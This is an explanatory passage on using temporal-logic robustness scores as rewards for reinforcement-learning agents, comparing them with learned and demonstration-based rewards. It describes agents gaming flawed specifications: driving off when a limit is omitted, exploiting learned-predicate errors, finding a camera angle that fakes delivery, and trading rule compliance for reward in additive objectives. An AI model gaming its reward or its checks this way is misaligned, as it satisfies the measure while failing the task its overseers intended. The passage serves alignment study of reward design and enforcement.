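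A robustness score doesn't depend on which runs anyone has seen. The line robot's score falls beyond 4.5 however long the agent has trained. If the designer forgets the limit of 6, however, the formula becomes "eventually x ≥ 3", the score becomes m − 3, and the agent drives off in the same way. A designer can catch this mistake by testing the formula on one invented run that goes to 100, which scores 97. With a neural network, nobody knows in advance which inputs to try. People often miss gaps in formulas too, as the capture-the-flag study found, so testing a formula helps only if somebody thinks of the right run.

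Strong optimisation can cause harm even when the formula is correct, since a better optimiser is more likely to find a gamble that raises the average score. Clipping the score can prevent this. Capping a learned reward may not, because the network may give a terrible run the highest permitted reward.

Research on robustness scores has no established equivalent of the 2022 curves. A straightforward experiment would train agents for longer and longer on a formula with a known flaw and plot how often they satisfy the intended one. The nearest evidence comes from Pan and colleagues' experiments with flawed hand-written rewards. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* notes that more capable agents in those experiments often earned a higher stated reward and a lower true one. Using a formula instead of a hand-written reward would not prevent the same trend.

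### What people supply and what they can check

The three approaches ask for different kinds of effort.

| | Robustness score | Reward fitted to choices | Reward inferred from demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| People supply | Clauses, thresholds, deadlines and comparable units | Judgments between pairs of runs | Runs that perform the task |
| Errors come from | Missing or wrong clauses, misleading sensors | Inconsistent judges, kinds of run that nobody compared | Clumsy demonstrators, several rewards that fit equally well |
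| Possible checks before training | Contradictions, trivially true clauses, scores of invented runs | Accuracy on choices kept back from fitting | Probability of demonstrations kept back from fitting |
| Hard to express | Qualities that people recognise but can't define | Rare dangers, exact deadlines | Prohibitions, tasks that nobody can perform |

A single comparison is easy to make, but making many is tiring. Karagulle and colleagues found that even 50 pairs could overwhelm participants, and that all of the models predicted people's choices less well when those people answered repeated questions less consistently. Weighted STL requires people to write formulas as well as compare pairs. The Formula 1 study lists the need for expertise in writing temporal logic as its main limitation.

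Some goals cannot be written as formulas. Puranic and colleagues give "tying a knot" and "fluency in motion" in robotic surgery as examples that even experts struggle to formalise, and they use human ratings instead of robustness scores for these. Helpfulness is even harder to formalise because it depends on who is asking and why, so no single measurable quantity captures it. A designer can write predicates for things that often go with helpfulness, such as replying within ten seconds, but an agent can satisfy those with a quick, useless answer.

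A neural network can supply the missing predicate. If a network h rates the helpfulness of each reply from 0 to 1, "h ≥ 0.8" is a valid predicate, and "always (if asked, then eventually{0–10 s} h ≥ 0.8)" is a valid formula. The formula's logic is exact, but its margins are calculated from the outputs of a learned reward model.

The theorem of Donzé and Maler still gives a guarantee when the network's errors are small. For example, if every learned margin is within 0.1 of the true one, a score above 0.1 proves that the run satisfies the formula. But an agent in training looks for high scores, and it may find them in situations where the network's error is much larger than 0.1.

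Temporal operators can also amplify small errors. If a camera system wrongly reports a parcel as delivered in 1% of time steps, and the errors are independent, it makes at least one false report in 63% of 100-step runs. "Eventually delivered" then counts as satisfied in most runs even if the robot never moves. Requiring the report to persist for several steps would help against random errors, but not against an agent that has found an angle from which the camera is always wrong.

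According to *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (2025), much of the literature assumes that the formula is given and that the agent can observe its propositions, sometimes with noise. The paper's method instead learns both the task's automaton and its events from raw observations such as images. This removes the need to write a formula by hand, but also the independent statement of the task that made a formula useful for checking.

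### Formulas beside other rewards

Formulas suit clear limits and learned rewards suit qualities that are hard to define, so a natural design uses each for its own part of the objective. The simplest way to combine them is to add their scores, but then the agent can accept a lower score on one in exchange for a higher score on the other.

A large enough penalty limits how often the best policy violates the formula to gain learned reward. If the learned reward for each run is between 0 and 1, and every run that violates the formula loses a fixed penalty B, then a policy that violates it with probability q averages at most 1 − qB. If some policy always satisfies the formula, that policy averages at least 0. The best policy must average at least 0 too, so its q is at most 1/B. With B = 100, it violates the formula in at most 1% of runs, however inaccurate the learned reward is. This limit depends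 only on whether each run satisfies the formula, though a graded score may still help the agent learn.

*Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps logical rules separate from the task reward during training. It translates LTL rules into automata that monitor the agent, and each violation produces a penalty. Agents trained this way violated the rules less often and remained competitive on the task. The designer still weights each rule by how serious a violation is. The task reward in such a method could be learned, but its errors would still affect any behavior the rules don't constrain.

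*Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) adds constraints, written in a version of LTL for finite runs, to the training of transformer policies that learn from recorded data without acting in the environment. One practical difficulty is making the recorded data, the network's symbols and the formula checker use the same end point for each run. Otherwise, an "eventually" condition that has not yet been met could count as failed in training but as pending in evaluation.

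Language models can also write the structured part of the reward. In the September quadruped study, GPT-5.5's formulas had no clear advantage over its ordinary reward code. *RM-VLM* (2026) produces reward machines from plain-language descriptions and links them to camera images. A reward machine advances when a labelling function marks certain propositions as true in the current state. If that function wrongly labels a door as open, the machine advances and gives the reward, even if the language model interpreted the task correctly.

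Temporal logic has also reached the training of language-model agents that call software tools. *AgentLTL* (2026) trains them on the reward

R = w_C · C + w_A · A + w_D · D,

where C measures compliance with temporal rules, A measures the correctness of the answer, and D rewards similarity to a reference sequence of tool calls. The reference sequence acts as a demonstration, so the objective combines rules with examples. Because the terms add up, breaking a rule pays whenever the weighted gain in the other two terms is larger than the weighted loss in C. With equal weights, for instance, an agent would give up 0.3 of compliance for 0.5 of correctness.

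Robustness scores may be less useful for these agents than for robots. A typical rule might require the agent to verify a checksum before it transfers a file. The agent either does this or doesn't, so there is no margin to measure. If every predicate scores +1 or −1, so does the whole formula, and training loses the graded feedback that made the scores attractive. In *AgentLTL*, partial credit comes from the other terms, which give a small reward even to a badly wrong answer if it is correctly formatted. Rules about spending limits or response times do have margins, so STL could be useful for those.

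Software can also enforce many rules on tool use directly. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents Agent-C, which uses a logic solver to check each step while the agent runs and makes the model generate a different one if the first would break the rules. In its benchmarks, Agent-C achieved 100% compliance and completed at least as many tasks as the best competing guardrail systems. An agent under such a system can't break the enforced rules to gain reward, whatever it learned in training. A robot skidding towards a wall can't take back its last step in a comparable way, so physical tasks rely more on the training objective to prevent violations.
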